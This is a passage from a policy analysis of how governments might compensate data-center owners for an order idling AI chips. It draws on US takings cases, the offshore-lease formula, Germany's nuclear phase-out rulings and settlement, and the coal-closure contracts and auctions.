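In an otherwise unchanged market, the fall in a site's market value should equal its lost profit, because a buyer would deduct the missing year's income from the price. Paying the owner both amounts would therefore compensate the same loss twice. The two amounts differ when the order, or something that happens alongside it, changes what the chips can earn afterwards.

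Suppose the example site's chips have four years of use left, rents again fall 30 percent a year, and running costs stay at 250 a year. Before interest and excluding the building, the chips would earn 1,250, 800, 485 and 265 in those four years, or 2,800 in total. The table shows how much of this remains under three versions of a 12-month order.

| What happens to new chips during the order | Earnings left | Fall in value |
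|---|---|---|
| They keep arriving at the usual pace | 1,450 | 1,350 |
| Makers stockpile them, and rents restart at half the old level | 790 | 2,010 |
| Production stops, and rents restart where they left off | 2,700 | 100 |

A stockpile of new machines is worse for the owner than a steady supply, because they would all come onto the market on the day the order ends.

If chip production stops as well, the site's income is mostly delayed. The owner pays 100 to look after the idle site and 250 for another year's interest, so it loses about 350, the same as its cash fixed costs. Compensating the owner for lost profit would then greatly overpay it, because it would receive a year's income from the government and earn nearly the same income from customers a year later. This assumes that demand returns unchanged and the chips survive storage. If demand grew during the stoppage, some owners might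 gain from the order. Much of the loss would fall instead on chip makers, who would have their own claims.

*The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a 100-megawatt site one year late costs $543 million. This is well below the lost profit in the example, even though the estimate assumes higher rents. Companies usually buy chips at the end of construction, so an owner whose project is late hasn't yet spent most of the money. The estimate therefore suits a half-built site if the order comes before its chips arrive, but it could mislead officials if they applied it to a running site, where it would be much too low.

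A worldwide order also removes the market a valuer would normally consult. Hardly anyone would buy chips that nobody may run, so resale prices would collapse. Rents for any chips governments exempted, such as those serving hospitals, would soar because many customers would compete for very few machines. An owner who claimed compensation at those rents would be asking for a price that existed only because the order had idled everyone else's chips.

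In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to pay a tugboat's owner for the part of the boat's value that came from the government's own wartime need for tugs. By the same logic, a court should measure the owner's loss by the rents that chips would have earned without the order. Nobody can observe those rents, so the valuer has to start from the last prices before the order and guess how they would have changed.

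Rental rates for AI chips would have been hard to guess in late 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply after years of apparently unlimited demand. SpaceX cut its rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Parekh adds that US curbs on Chinese companies' remote access to chips may free more capacity for American developers. Compensation based on SpaceX's earlier rent would have been over 40 percent higher than compensation based on the later rent.

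A company that owns chips and also sells access to its own models could base its claim on what the chips would rent for, or on what it charges customers for tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI developers usually bill. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that the two prices moved in opposite directions during 2026. Rent is probably the better basis, because token revenue also pays for the model and the staff who built it, and because the same rate can then apply to every owner of the same chip. Germany's nuclear settlement similarly used a price per megawatt-hour. The equivalent here would be a price per chip-hour for each type of chip.

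Finally, prices may fall before the order. Suppose investors come to believe that there is a 40 percent chance of an order that would cost the example site 1,350, and they expect no compensation. The site's price drops by 540 in advance and by the other 810 on the day of the order. An official who compares prices just before and after the announcement will find a loss of 810. That is correct for someone who bought at a discount the week before, but an owner from before the rumors lost the full 1,350. If investors expect full compensation, the price may not move at all, and the same comparison will show no loss. A market-value formula therefore needs a valuation date before the order became likely, and it would be hard to agree on one when plans to idle chips have been public since at least January 2025.

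### Temporary seizure of a business

Two cases from the Second World War established how American courts value business property that the government takes temporarily. An idling order probably isn't this kind of taking, but a court that did find a taking would start from these cases, and a legislature that wanted an existing standard might too.

In *United States v. General Motors* (1945), the government took a Chicago warehouse for one year because the Army needed it. General Motors had leased the warehouse for 20 years and filled it with car parts. A jury awarded $38,597.86, based on the rent for empty floor space. General Motors still owed its landlord about $40,000 for the year, and it offered to prove that moving out had cost more than $46,000 and that it had lost more than $31,000 in fixtures. The U.S. Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It held that compensation should be the rent a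 short-term occupier would have paid to a tenant who had to clear out and later return. Moving costs counted as evidence of that rent, and the government had to pay separately for damaged fixtures. The Court excluded lost goodwill and injury to the business from compensation.

For a data center, the closest equivalent to moving costs would be the expense of shutting down and restarting safely. A voluntary tenant would have to cover that expense to get the owner's agreement, so it would raise the hypothetical rent. Machines that failed during a year in storage would be comparable to the damaged fixtures.

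In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court considered what the Army owed for occupying a family-owned laundry in Omaha from November 1942 to March 1946. The Army used the laundry to wash soldiers' clothes, and the company had to stop serving its own customers. A jury awarded $70,000 a year in rent, plus $45,776.03 for wear on the machinery beyond the ordinary. The company wanted the difference between the property's market value when the Army arrived and its value when the Army left. The Court refused, because an owner whose property had held its value would then get nothing for years of lost use. For chips, the company's method would also count losses that the order didn't cause, because chips lose value every year whether or not anyone idles them.

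The rent the jury awarded in *Kimball* was meant to cover taxes, insurance, normal depreciation and a return on the physical assets. The example site has 100 in running costs and 650 in depreciation. If the allowed return matched only the owner's interest of 250, the rent would be 1,000, the same as total fixed costs. If it also included the site's usual profit, the rent would be 1,350. The parties would therefore argue mostly over a fair rate of return on AI chips, and owners could point to the bond buyers who want 15 percent.

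The Court also held, by five votes to four, that the government had to pay for the temporary loss of the laundry's customer relationships. When the government takes a property permanently, the owner can move the business elsewhere and keep its customers, but the laundry had to wait because its money was tied up in a plant that might be returned any year. The dissenters objected that the Army had never used the customer list and shouldn't have to buy it. The majority required solid evidence that a purchaser would have paid for such relationships. An AI company would struggle to provide that evidence after a worldwide order, because its customers would have few competitors to switch to.

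Payments of this kind count as taxable income. In *Commissioner v. Gillette Motor Transport* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a trucking company owed ordinary income tax on the fair rental value it was paid for its facilities while the government controlled them during wartime. Compensation for idle chips should therefore be calculated before tax, as in the example. If Congress made the compensation tax-free, the same sum would leave a profitable owner better off than running the site.

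Courts use a less generous method for some temporary restrictions on land. In *Wheeler v. City of Pleasant Grove* (1987), which concerned a blocked apartment project in Alabama, a federal appeals court based the award on a market rate of return on the value removed by the ban, for the period it was in force. This makes sense for land, which is still there afterwards. In the example, this method would yield only about 200 at a 7 percent return, even if the order temporarily reduced the chips' value from 2,800 to zero. The owner would have lost more than six times as much, unless chip production had stopped too.

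### The offshore-lease formula

Congress has already written a compensation formula for one industry that the government might need to stop. The U.S. Code's *Administration of leasing*, which governs seabed leases on the outer continental shelf, lets the Interior Secretary suspend work on a lease when there is a threat of serious harm to life, property or the environment. The company gets no payment for the suspension, but its lease is extended by the same length of time. The Secretary can cancel the lease if the danger, which may be to national security, will not recede within a reasonable period and the advantages of canceling outweigh those of continuing. The suspension must first have lasted five years, unless the company asks for the lease to be canceled sooner.

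A canceled company receives the lesser of two amounts:

- **Fair value** is what the canceled rights were worth on that date, counting expected revenue and expected costs, including the cost of obeying regulations.
- **Unrecovered spending** is what the company paid for the lease and its development, plus interest, minus the revenue it has already received, also with interest.

The company has to prove both. For leases from before September 18, 1978, the statute uses fair value alone, so Congress did not impose the lower ceiling on companies that had already signed leases.

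The example site shows how this would work for a permanent removal of chips. Suppose the owner spent 4,400 on the site, earned 2,100 in the first year and then 1,500 and 1,050. Ignoring interest and any value left in the building, the formula gives these results:

| Removal after | Fair value | Unrecovered spending | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2,800 | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| Two years | 1,550 | 800 | 800 |
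| Three years | 750 | 0 | 0 |

An owner whose site does well soon recovers its spending and is then owed no compensation, even though the chips could still earn money. An owner whose site does badly receives no more than fair value. If rents had halved before a removal after one year, the chips would be worth about 900, and the owner would receive that instead of the 2,300 it hadn't recovered. The government never pays for expected profits beyond the original investment or for losses from a bad investment. This is attractive for public budgets, though owners would object that they bear every loss and give up the gains.

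The rule on suspensions suits oil better than chips. Oil, like the gold in the wartime mines, is still there after a delay, so a company that loses two years and gets two years added to its lease has lost mainly interest and overheads. Extra time would help a data center's owner only with the parts that last. A government might extend the site's permits, tax reliefs and land lease by the length of the order at little cost to itself.

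Data centers on federal land have no such formula. According to Latitude Media, the Energy Department leases out sites such as Piketon, Ohio, where a developer plans a 10-gigawatt campus. The department grants these leases under a section of the Atomic Energy Act and general property law, neither of which sets out what the company would receive if the government took the land back. Congress could add a formula before most of these sites have chips installed, so that companies would know the terms when they invest.

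### The bill for a whole country

For 1 gigawatt of servers, ten times the example, the figures for a 12-month order are $3.5 billion in cash fixed costs, $10 billion in total fixed costs and $13.5 billion in lost profit. The total number of gigawatts is harder to establish. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the worldwide power draw of AI compute in July 2026 at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's. According to *The Compute Coalition*, about three-quarters of high-performance AI compute was in the United States in 2025. A US total of 15 to 30 gigawatts is consistent with both, and the table uses 20 as a working assumption.

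| 12-month order, all US AI compute | At 20 gigawatts | At 15 to 30 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Cash fixed costs | $70 billion | $53–105 billion |
| Total fixed costs | $200 billion | $150–300 billion |
| Lost profit | $270 billion | $200–405 billion |

These estimates are rough. The real stock includes chips of different ages and models, and no public register records who owns them or what they earn. The middle figure for lost profit is about 0.8 percent of US annual output. Epoch AI's cost model, which puts the full annual cost of a gigawatt at $8.5 billion including power, would reduce the estimate of total fixed costs from $200 billion to about $160 billion. A rent of $10 an hour on every chip would raise lost profit from $270 billion to $450 billion.

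A 24-month order would cost owners about $450 billion in lost profit, rather than the $540 billion that doubling the 12-month loss would give, because by the second year the chips would have earned 30 percent less anyway. Exemptions would reduce the loss, and a ban on training that still allowed inference would reduce it much further. Officials would also have to avoid counting the same loss twice when a chip owner and its customers both claim compensation.

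Any such estimate quickly goes out of date. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. At $44 billion per gigawatt, that would buy about 15 gigawatts, so one year's spending could nearly double the amount of compute that an order would idle. As a result, a budget that Congress approved in January might cover little more than half the claims by December.

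Whether chip production also stops could matter as much as the number of gigawatts idled. If production stopped for the same 12 months and demand then returned, owners would lose about the $70 billion in cash fixed costs. Under a statute that compensated lost profit, they would still receive $270 billion, about $200 billion of it for income that was only delayed by a year.

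## How German courts shaped the payments for closed nuclear plants

Courts considered many of these questions in disputes over Germany's nuclear phase-out. In 2011 parliament set closing dates for the country's 17 reactors. The four companies that ran them, E.ON, RWE, EnBW and the Swedish state-owned Vattenfall, went to court, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them €2.428 billion. Most of that money compensated them for losing a legal right to produce a fixed quantity of electricity, which owners of AI compute don't have.

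### Production allowances and the 2010 extension

Germany's nuclear phase-out began with a 2002 statute based on an agreement with the companies. The statute gave each reactor an allowance of electricity it could still produce and required it to close once the allowance was used up, but set no closing dates. Fehling and Overkamp explain in a German law journal that the calculation assumed an operating life of 32 years per plant. The aim was to let owners recover their investment and earn a reasonable profit. The allowances totaled about 2,623 terawatt-hours (TWh), or roughly 262 years of output from one typical reactor. Owners could transfer unused amounts, generally from older plants to newer ones.

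RWE also received an allowance for its Mülheim-Kärlich reactor, which had already shut for good. In return, it dropped a damages suit against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate.

In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government added more than 1,804 TWh to the 2002 allowances, an average of 12 more years per reactor. According to *Die Schlussrechnung*, a German commentary on the final bill, the extension was for 8 or 14 years depending on the plant, and the companies were to split the proceeds equally with the federal government. After the Fukushima reactors melted down in March 2011, a statute that July canceled the 2010 allowances and gave every German reactor a final closing date. Eight lost the right to operate that August, and the last were to close by the end of 2022. The 2002 allowances stayed in force, but some owners would no longer have time to use them up.

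### The three-month shutdown order of March 2011

Before parliament passed that statute, the government had shut reactors down by administrative order. Days after the accident, Merkel announced a three-month moratorium, and state regulators ordered the oldest reactors to stay offline during a safety review. The moratorium is the closest German precedent for an order to idle AI compute, because it was temporary, the owners kept title, and its purpose was to gain time.

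RWE challenged the order against its Biblis plant in Hesse. The state's environment ministry had relied on a clause in the Atomic Energy Act that lets regulators halt a plant when its condition may be dangerous. In February 2013, Hesse's Higher Administrative Court ruled that the order was unlawful because the ministry had not given RWE a hearing, had not established the danger that the clause requires, and had not properly exercised its discretion. The Federal Administrative Court refused to allow an appeal.

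Winning that case did not bring RWE any money. To win damages under German rules on official liability, a company must show that officials were at fault, and it gets nothing if it carelessly failed to use a legal remedy that would have prevented the loss. RWE sought €235 million from Hesse and the federal government. E.ON sought about €380 million for two other reactors, but it had never challenged the shutdown orders. A regional court in Hanover dismissed E.ON's claim in July 2016 because a prompt challenge would have suspended the orders and let the reactors run.

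RWE's prompt legal challenge had suspended its order, but the company left the reactor off anyway. The defendants could therefore argue that RWE had caused its own loss. No court decided whether it had, because both companies dropped their damages claims as part of a wider deal with the government on the cost of nuclear waste.

A German regulator that tried to idle data centers under a general safety power would face the same objection as Hesse's ministry, unless it could identify a danger at the specific site. Owners would also have to challenge the order quickly. An owner that complied out of goodwill and sued for its losses afterwards might recover nothing, as happened to E.ON. The Hanover court's reasoning would be weaker if the regulator made the order immediately enforceable, because filing a lawsuit would then not be enough to let the owner switch its chips back on.

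### The 2016 judgment

The Federal Constitutional Court, which can strike down acts of parliament, upheld most of the July 2011 statute in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016). The court accepted that parliament could speed up the phase-out to protect life, health and the environment, even though Fukushima had revealed nothing new about the safety of German reactors. It reasoned that whether to tolerate a very unlikely but enormous accident is largely a political judgment, which an accident abroad can legitimately change.

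The companies argued that parliament had expropriated them, which would have required compensation under the constitution. The court disagreed. It defined expropriation as the state taking property from an owner and acquiring it for itself or someone else, and Germany had acquired nothing. Under this definition, a restriction on use is not an expropriation even if it destroys almost all of the property's value.

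Parliament still had to keep the burden on owners proportionate. The court said that exemptions and transition periods should normally achieve this, and that payment is necessary only in exceptional cases. It added that owners must challenge a disproportionate restriction itself, rather than accept it and then claim money for it. The Hanover court had applied much the same principle to E.ON five months earlier.

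Parliament did not have to pay for the canceled 2010 allowances. The companies had given nothing in return for them, and they had had only a few months to adapt their business to the extension. This was by far the most valuable part of the ruling for the government. At the price per megawatt-hour (MWh) it later paid for other allowances, 1,804 TWh would have cost about €60 billion. (That is only a rough guide to scale, since the reactors would have produced much of this electricity decades later.)

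The court did find two losses that parliament could not leave uncompensated.

Vattenfall and RWE would not be able to use all of their 2002 electricity allowances in their own reactors before those reactors closed. Vattenfall would be left with about 46 TWh, or around 30 percent of its original allocation. RWE would be left with 36 to 42 TWh, which was only 5 to 6 percent of its allocation but about four years of output from one reactor. The 2002 allowances had stronger protection than those of 2010 because parliament had granted them to make the original phase-out fair and had encouraged owners to rely on them.

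The loss was harder to justify because the companies were treated unequally. E.ON and EnBW could use all their allowances and would have capacity to spare. Parliament could have avoided this difference by staggering the closing dates differently. For example, Vattenfall's Krümmel reactor had to close after 27 years, while the others got roughly the promised 32. The government could not convincingly explain why.

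The court also rejected the idea that Vattenfall and RWE could just sell what they couldn't use. Only E.ON and EnBW could buy, and E.ON had two-thirds to three-quarters of the buying power, so the buyers could largely set the price.

In 2010, parliament extended the time that nuclear plants could run, and owners invested in their plants because of it. The court protected investments made between October 28, 2010, when parliament voted for the extension, and March 16, 2011, when the environment ministry gave notice of the moratorium. Owners who invested earlier, relying on the coalition agreement or draft bill that had promised the extension, did so at their own risk.

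Parliament could choose to let some reactors run longer, guarantee that owners could sell their electricity allowances on reasonable terms, or pay the owners. A payment had to be adequate but did not have to match the full value of the loss. Owners could not be compensated for both an unusable allowance and the investment meant to produce that electricity.

### Why the 2018 repair law failed

The court gave parliament until June 30, 2018 to fix the statute. Parliament passed an amendment that promised money for both losses, which the government expected to cost up to €1 billion. Vattenfall challenged the amendment and won. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 29 September 2020* (2020), the amendment had never taken effect. Under its terms, it would take effect only if the European Commission approved the payments under EU rules on state aid or stated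 in a binding communication that they needed no approval. The Commission's staff had sent only an informal letter, which the German environment ministry wrongly treated as binding.

The court added that the amendment would not have solved the problem anyway. It made compensation conditional on owners first trying in good faith to sell their unused allowances at a reasonable price, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *A Battle on Two Fronts* (2021). The judges accepted that an owner who turned down a reasonable offer could be denied compensation. But owners could not know which offers officials would later consider reasonable, so they had to accept a possibly unfair price or risk getting nothing.

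The other defect was that Vattenfall's compensation could be reduced twice. Vattenfall owned half of Krümmel and two-thirds of another reactor, Brunsbüttel, and E.ON's subsidiary PreussenElektra owned the rest. The amendment limited compensation to Vattenfall's share of the unused electricity. If 100 MWh were left at Krümmel, the state would pay for 50. But the money would go to the company that ran the plant, and Vattenfall might then have to give half of it to its co-owner, leaving Vattenfall with payment for 25. Many data centers also have several owners, and a compensation statute that reduces a payment for shared ownership would need to prevent the owners' contracts from reducing it again.

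Under the amendment, companies would also have learned what they were owed only in 2023, 12 years after the first reactors closed, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*.

### The 2021 settlement

After losing twice, the government negotiated. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Achtzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2021), the federal government's bill to carry out the deal, predicted that any solution imposed without the companies' consent would lead to years of further litigation. The bill allotted the following sums, in millions of euros:

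| Company | Unusable 2002 allowances | Investments made for the extension | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425.4 | – | 1,425.4 |
| RWE | 860.4 | 20.0 | 880.4 |
| EnBW | – | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| E.ON (PreussenElektra) | – | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| **Total** | **2,285.8** | **142.5** | **2,428.3** |

The government paid €33.22 for each MWh that RWE or Vattenfall could not produce, including 25.9 TWh for RWE. Officials calculated this rate by taking actual electricity prices from 2019 onward, subtracting the full cost of production, and adjusting for interest, the tax the companies would owe on the money, and other factors. An accounting firm checked the method and found the result reasonable. The aim was to put RWE and Vattenfall in the same position as competitors that could still use their allowances in those years.

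The constitutional court left both the form and the amount of compensation to parliament, according to the contract (Bundesregierung, *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs*, 2021).

The state and PreussenElektra both paid Vattenfall, because PreussenElektra could still use some of Vattenfall's electricity. According to *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*, a summary by the environment ministry (BMU), the state paid the full €33.22 per MWh on about 35.3 TWh. PreussenElektra bought another 13 TWh at €13.92 per MWh, and the state added €19.30 to bring Vattenfall up to the same price. Vattenfall received €1,606 million in all, including €181 million from PreussenElektra that taxpayers did not have to pay.

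Market prices for the allowances would have been a poor guide to their value. Before the 2020 ruling, Vattenfall and PreussenElektra had agreed on €27.83 per MWh. Vattenfall later told the environment ministry that this was never adequate, because E.ON could largely dictate the price and the 2018 amendment had put Vattenfall under pressure to sell. In the 2021 talks PreussenElektra refused to go above €13.92, half the earlier price, probably because it owned half of Krümmel and would have got back half of anything it paid the plant under the old arrangement. The state used a higher price than either of these.

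Delay could lower or raise the bill. The court's 2016 forecasts implied 36 to 42 TWh of unusable electricity for RWE, but the settlement covered only 25.9 TWh. Paying for the forecast amount in 2016, at the settlement's price, would have cost €330 million to €540 million more. The 2021 deal was also well timed for the government, because the average German wholesale price rose from about €30 per MWh in 2020 to about €235 in 2022. A formula that used later prices could have produced a far larger bill.

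EU law limited how much the government could pay. The Commission told Germany that it did not need formal approval as long as the payments met the constitutional court's requirements without exceeding them. If the Commission or an EU court later found that the money was unlawful aid, the bill required the companies to repay it with interest. An EU country that paid owners of idled AI compute more than its constitution required would probably need the Commission's approval first.

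### Vattenfall's arbitration claim

Unlike its German competitors, Vattenfall could also seek compensation under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy. In 2012 it brought a claim against Germany for about €4.7 billion plus interest before a tribunal at the World Bank's arbitration center in Washington. Germany argued that EU law barred companies in one member state from bringing such claims against another, but the tribunal rejected that objection in 2018. The tribunal had not yet ruled on whether Germany owed anything when the settlement ended the case. Each side paid its own costs, and they split the tribunal's fees.

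Germany paid Vattenfall €1,425 million, about 30 percent of its claim before interest. Jochen Flasbarth, the senior environment official who signed the contract for the ministry, said the price was well below the sum at stake in the Washington arbitration, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros*. The environmental group BUND still thought the companies got far too much. Vattenfall's chief executive, Anna Borg, called the deal acceptable, though a conservative implementation of the German rulings.

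It is hard to say how much the arbitration raised the payment. Vattenfall already had two favorable constitutional rulings, and RWE, which had no treaty claim, received the same €33.22. This suggests that the payment resulted mainly from the constitutional rulings. But the arbitration may still have raised it, because the government wanted to end every dispute at once and the tribunal could have been more generous than the German judges. The tribunal did not have to follow their view that the 2010 allowances deserved no compensation.

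### How the rulings would apply to AI compute

An order that idled chips in Germany would not be an expropriation under the court's 2016 definition, because the state would not acquire the chips. Owners would have to argue that the burden was disproportionate, without the nuclear companies' best argument, which was that a 2002 law had granted them electricity allowances they could no longer use. Those allowances accounted for about 94 percent of the settlement. No law promises data center owners a set number of chip-hours, so they have mainly an expectation of future business, and the court said that the constitution does not protect mere prospects of revenue and profit.

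The other 6 percent is more relevant because the court's reasoning on investments did not depend on an allowance. If parliament heavily restricts the use of property, it must at least consider compensating people who invested in reasonable reliance on the existing law. An owner would have a good case if parliament had passed a law to encourage large data centers and then idled them a few months later. Speeches, strategies and coalition agreements would probably not be enough, since the court discounted similar promises made before the 2010 vote. A formal warning that an order was coming could end protection for later investments, as the moratorium notice did.

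The court also gave parliament unusual freedom because nuclear power was a high-risk technology with heavy public support and unsolved waste problems. It is unclear whether AI compute belongs in that category. The argument about unlikely but enormous accidents fits it well. However, unlike a reactor, a data center has many different uses, and many of them are harmless, so judges might ask why parliament did not ban only the dangerous ones.

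Unequal treatment could matter more for chips than the lack of an allowance. An order that idled every large cluster for the same period would avoid the problem that Vattenfall and RWE faced, but exemptions would bring it back. If one cloud company could keep running because it served hospitals, a competitor with similar customers would ask why its own site had to close, and the government would have to justify the difference better than it did for Krümmel.

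State-owned companies, including those owned by foreign governments, normally cannot rely on German constitutional rights. The Federal Constitutional Court made an exception for Vattenfall, partly because EU law protects the freedom of companies from other member states to do business in Germany (press release, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act*, 2016). A data center owned by a government outside the EU could not count on the same exception.

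A legislature could copy the 2002 bargain by granting each owner a fixed number of chip-hours to use before a closing date. This would let owners plan and make any later loss easy to calculate. It would also create a protected position like the one that cost Germany €2.3 billion when it changed its policy. Because chips age quickly, an owner could eventually use its whole allowance and still have lost much of its income.

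The German price formula would also need changing for a temporary order, because it subtracts the full cost of production, including fixed costs that the owner must still pay while the order lasts. Under the formula, the owner of the example data center would receive $350 million for a 12-month order but lose $1,350 million in profit. A legislature that borrowed the formula would have to subtract only the costs the owner avoids by not operating, or compensate the owner for the fixed costs separately.

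Chip owners also could not wait as long as the German companies, which reached a settlement ten years after the first closures. Those companies were large utilities with other power plants, and they survived the delay. AI chips would be obsolete long before a payment that late arrived.

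## Contracts and auctions for closing German coal plants and US offshore wind projects

Germany's nuclear companies had to go to court for compensation, but when the country decided to stop burning coal for electricity by 2038, it set in advance how coal plant owners would be paid for closing, under a law of August 2020. The government negotiated contracts with the owners of plants that burn lignite, a soft brown coal used close to the mine. For hard coal, it held reverse auctions, in which owners bid the payment they would accept to stop and the lowest bids win.

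Germany gave the European Commission, which polices subsidies in the EU, two reasons for this choice. First, each lignite plant depends on a neighboring mine, so an auction with unpredictable winners would have disrupted mine planning. Second, two companies, RWE and LEAG, controlled 90 percent of lignite capacity, which made a competitive auction difficult. The second reason may also apply to AI compute, which has no mines but does have a few very large owners.

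### The lignite standby reserve

Germany had already paid plant owners under an arrangement similar to an idling order. From 2016, owners took eight lignite units off the market one after another and kept each ready to restart for four years before closing it permanently. They were paid the revenue each unit would have earned, minus the fuel, carbon allowances and other costs it avoided by not running. This is lost profit, the most generous of the annual measures in the data center example.

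The eight lignite units had a combined capacity of 2.7 gigawatts, and their owners received €1.6 billion. That is about €600 million per gigawatt, or €150 million per gigawatt for each year of standby. The example data center would lose $13.5 billion per gigawatt in a year, around 80 times as much after currency conversion. Germany could afford a generous formula because old lignite units earn little.

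In October 2022, after Russia cut its gas deliveries, the government let the five lignite units still in the standby reserve, about 1.9 gigawatts, sell electricity again. Hard-coal plants that the grid operators had kept in a separate reserve could also return. Mehrum, a plant near Hanover whose owner had won a closure auction the year before, was one of the first to do so. The lignite units left the market for good in March 2024.

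A government that pays owners to keep idled chips in working order could likewise restart them later, an option that a buyback would remove. In a treaty between rival states, though, that option is also a danger, because chips that can restart within days would be the easiest to cheat with.

### The contracts with RWE and LEAG

The 2020 law promised €2.6 billion to RWE for its plants in the Rhineland and €1.75 billion to LEAG for its plants in eastern Germany. Parliament approved the contract in January 2021. The companies accepted fixed closing dates, and RWE also promised not to sue. Germany had considered closing the plants without payment but thought this would interfere more with property rights. It also argued that legal certainty was worth paying for in itself.

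The government's consultants estimated what the plants would have earned without the law. They converted future sums into present values, meaning what the money is worth today, at a discount rate of 7.5 percent. The results appear in the European Commission's *State Aid SA.53625 (2020/N)* (2021), the decision that opened its inquiry:

| Present value, € million | RWE | LEAG |
|---|---|---|
| Forgone profits | 1,525 | 1,291 |
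| Agreed payment | 1,337 | 565 |

The forecasts of forgone profits that make both payments look modest in this table rested on doubtful assumptions. RWE's forecast included four units that were supposed to run until as late as 2061. Without them, its forgone profits were €640 million, less than half of what it would receive. LEAG's forecast was based on expanding into two new mining areas for which it had no permits. Vattenfall, the plants' previous owner, had planned for a smaller business. Under that plan, LEAG's forgone profits would have been €371 million, less than the agreed payment.

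Germany also pointed to the cost of reshaping the mines after an early closure. For RWE, another set of consultants estimated this cost at €1.9 billion to €2.3 billion, most of it for replanning the Hambach mine, where an ancient forest was to be preserved. For LEAG's mines in Lusatia, they estimated €14 million to €35 million in extra mining and financing costs. LEAG claimed about €2 billion in damage of all kinds.

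Environmental groups and other critics told the Commission that nobody could check the compensation amounts, because the law contained no formula. They estimated that about 90 percent of the plants would be at least 25 years old when they closed, and so had probably earned back their cost. They also thought that most of the plants were losing money and would have closed early anyway, but that owners now had a reason to keep them open until they were paid. Germany replied that the law set only the latest closing dates, and that owners who closed sooner would still get the full amount and so would gain nothing by waiting.

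This addresses the concern about delay but not the one about waste. If closing early doesn't reduce the payment, an owner who had always meant to close early also gets the full amount. The contracts did exclude some such owners. Two other companies, EnBW and Saale Energie, received nothing for their lignite units because the law did not require them to close earlier than they had planned.

### What the European Commission changed

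EU law treats a payment as State aid if it gives a company an advantage it could not have got otherwise, and such aid must not exceed the minimum needed. RWE argued that it was receiving damages for a loss of property, which would not count as aid. The Commission provisionally disagreed in March 2021. It thought the contracts very likely paid more than German law required, partly because many of the plants had already recovered their investment.

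It mainly doubted the forecasts. Germany had assumed that plants would run for 48 to 70 years, had used carbon prices from a 2018 projection, and had supplied detailed figures for only two units. One unit, Niederaußem D, had opened in 1968 and closed at the end of 2020. Germany claimed 14 more years of profit for this unit but could not confirm that it met the emission standards due to apply from August 2021.

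Germany had replaced the calculation by the time of the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2023), which dealt only with RWE. The new calculation counted profits only for units closing by March 2025, and only up to the end of 2026. It used market prices for future electricity and carbon allowances, taken from the two weeks before closure for units that had already closed and from autumn 2022 for the rest. Niederaußem D no longer added anything to the total. Forgone profits came to about €2.2 billion in present value, compared with €1.7 billion for the payment. DW's *EU approves Germany's payments for early coal exit* reported that the Commission accepted that the loss was "measurably higher" than the compensation.

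RWE's total stayed at €2.6 billion, although the reasons for it had almost completely changed. More than half of the loss in the first calculation came from units closing after 2030, while all of it in the second came from units closing by 2025, which a surge in electricity prices had made very profitable. The average German wholesale price more than tripled in 2021, to €96.8 per megawatt-hour, and more than doubled again in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. A payment that looked excessive in 2021 therefore looked cheap two years later. Neither the government nor RWE had foreseen this when they signed, and rents for AI chips are at least as hard to predict.

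In October 2022, RWE agreed to close its three newest units, about 3 gigawatts, in 2030 instead of 2038 for no extra payment. In exchange, it could run two older units until March 2024, 15 months longer than planned, while prices were high. Germany also shortened the payment schedule from 15 annual installments to ten, with the larger ones at the end.

LEAG waited until November 2025 for approval, and its terms changed more. According to Energie-Chronik's *Agreement on ending lignite-fired power generation can finally come into force* (2025), the Commission insisted on phased payments to avoid overpaying LEAG. LEAG first recovers the extra fixed costs of closing early, such as support for employees and additional work on the mines. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG* explains that the government will calculate forgone profits by formula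 only when each plant closes. The €1.75 billion is now a ceiling. World Energy reported a split of about €1.2 billion for social and mining costs and €550 million for forgone earnings, which the government can adjust for market conditions, carbon prices and the final closing date.

LEAG's terms would suit AI compute better than RWE's. An owner of idle chips could receive its provable fixed costs immediately, which would reassure its lenders, and compensation for lost profit later, once officials knew more about rents. Germany's new method for RWE would be harder to copy. It relied on a market where power companies can sell their output up to three years ahead, and valuing idle chips the same way would require a similarly deep market in future computing capacity.

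The review was far too slow to use for AI chips. After parliament approved the contract, RWE had to wait almost three years before its aid could be paid, and LEAG had to wait almost five.

### The hard-coal auctions

Owners of hard-coal plants bid a price per megawatt of capacity. If they offered more capacity than the government wanted, the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal grid regulator, ranked the bids by dividing each price by the plant's average yearly carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt over the previous three years. A €60,000 bid from a plant that emitted 4,000 tonnes a year per megawatt would beat a €30,000 bid from one that emitted 1,000 tonnes, because it would cost €15 per tonne of yearly emissions rather than €30.

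Each winner received the amount it bid, up to a price ceiling that fell over time. The regulator excluded plants in southern Germany from the first round because the grid needed them, and it ranked such plants lower in later rounds. Owners who held out risked getting nothing, because from 2027 the government could close the remaining plants without payment, starting with the oldest. From 2024 it could also do this to make up the shortfall if an auction drew too few bids.

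The regulator's results for the seven rounds were as follows:

| Bids due | Capacity sought (MW) | Capacity awarded (MW) | Price ceiling (€ per MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 4,000 | 4,788 | 165,000 |
| January 2021 | 1,500 | 1,514 | 155,000 |
| April 2021 | 2,481 | 2,133 | 155,000 |
| October 2021 | 433 | 533 | 116,000 |
| March 2022 | 1,223 | 1,016 | 107,000 |
| August 2022 | 699 | 472 | 98,000 |
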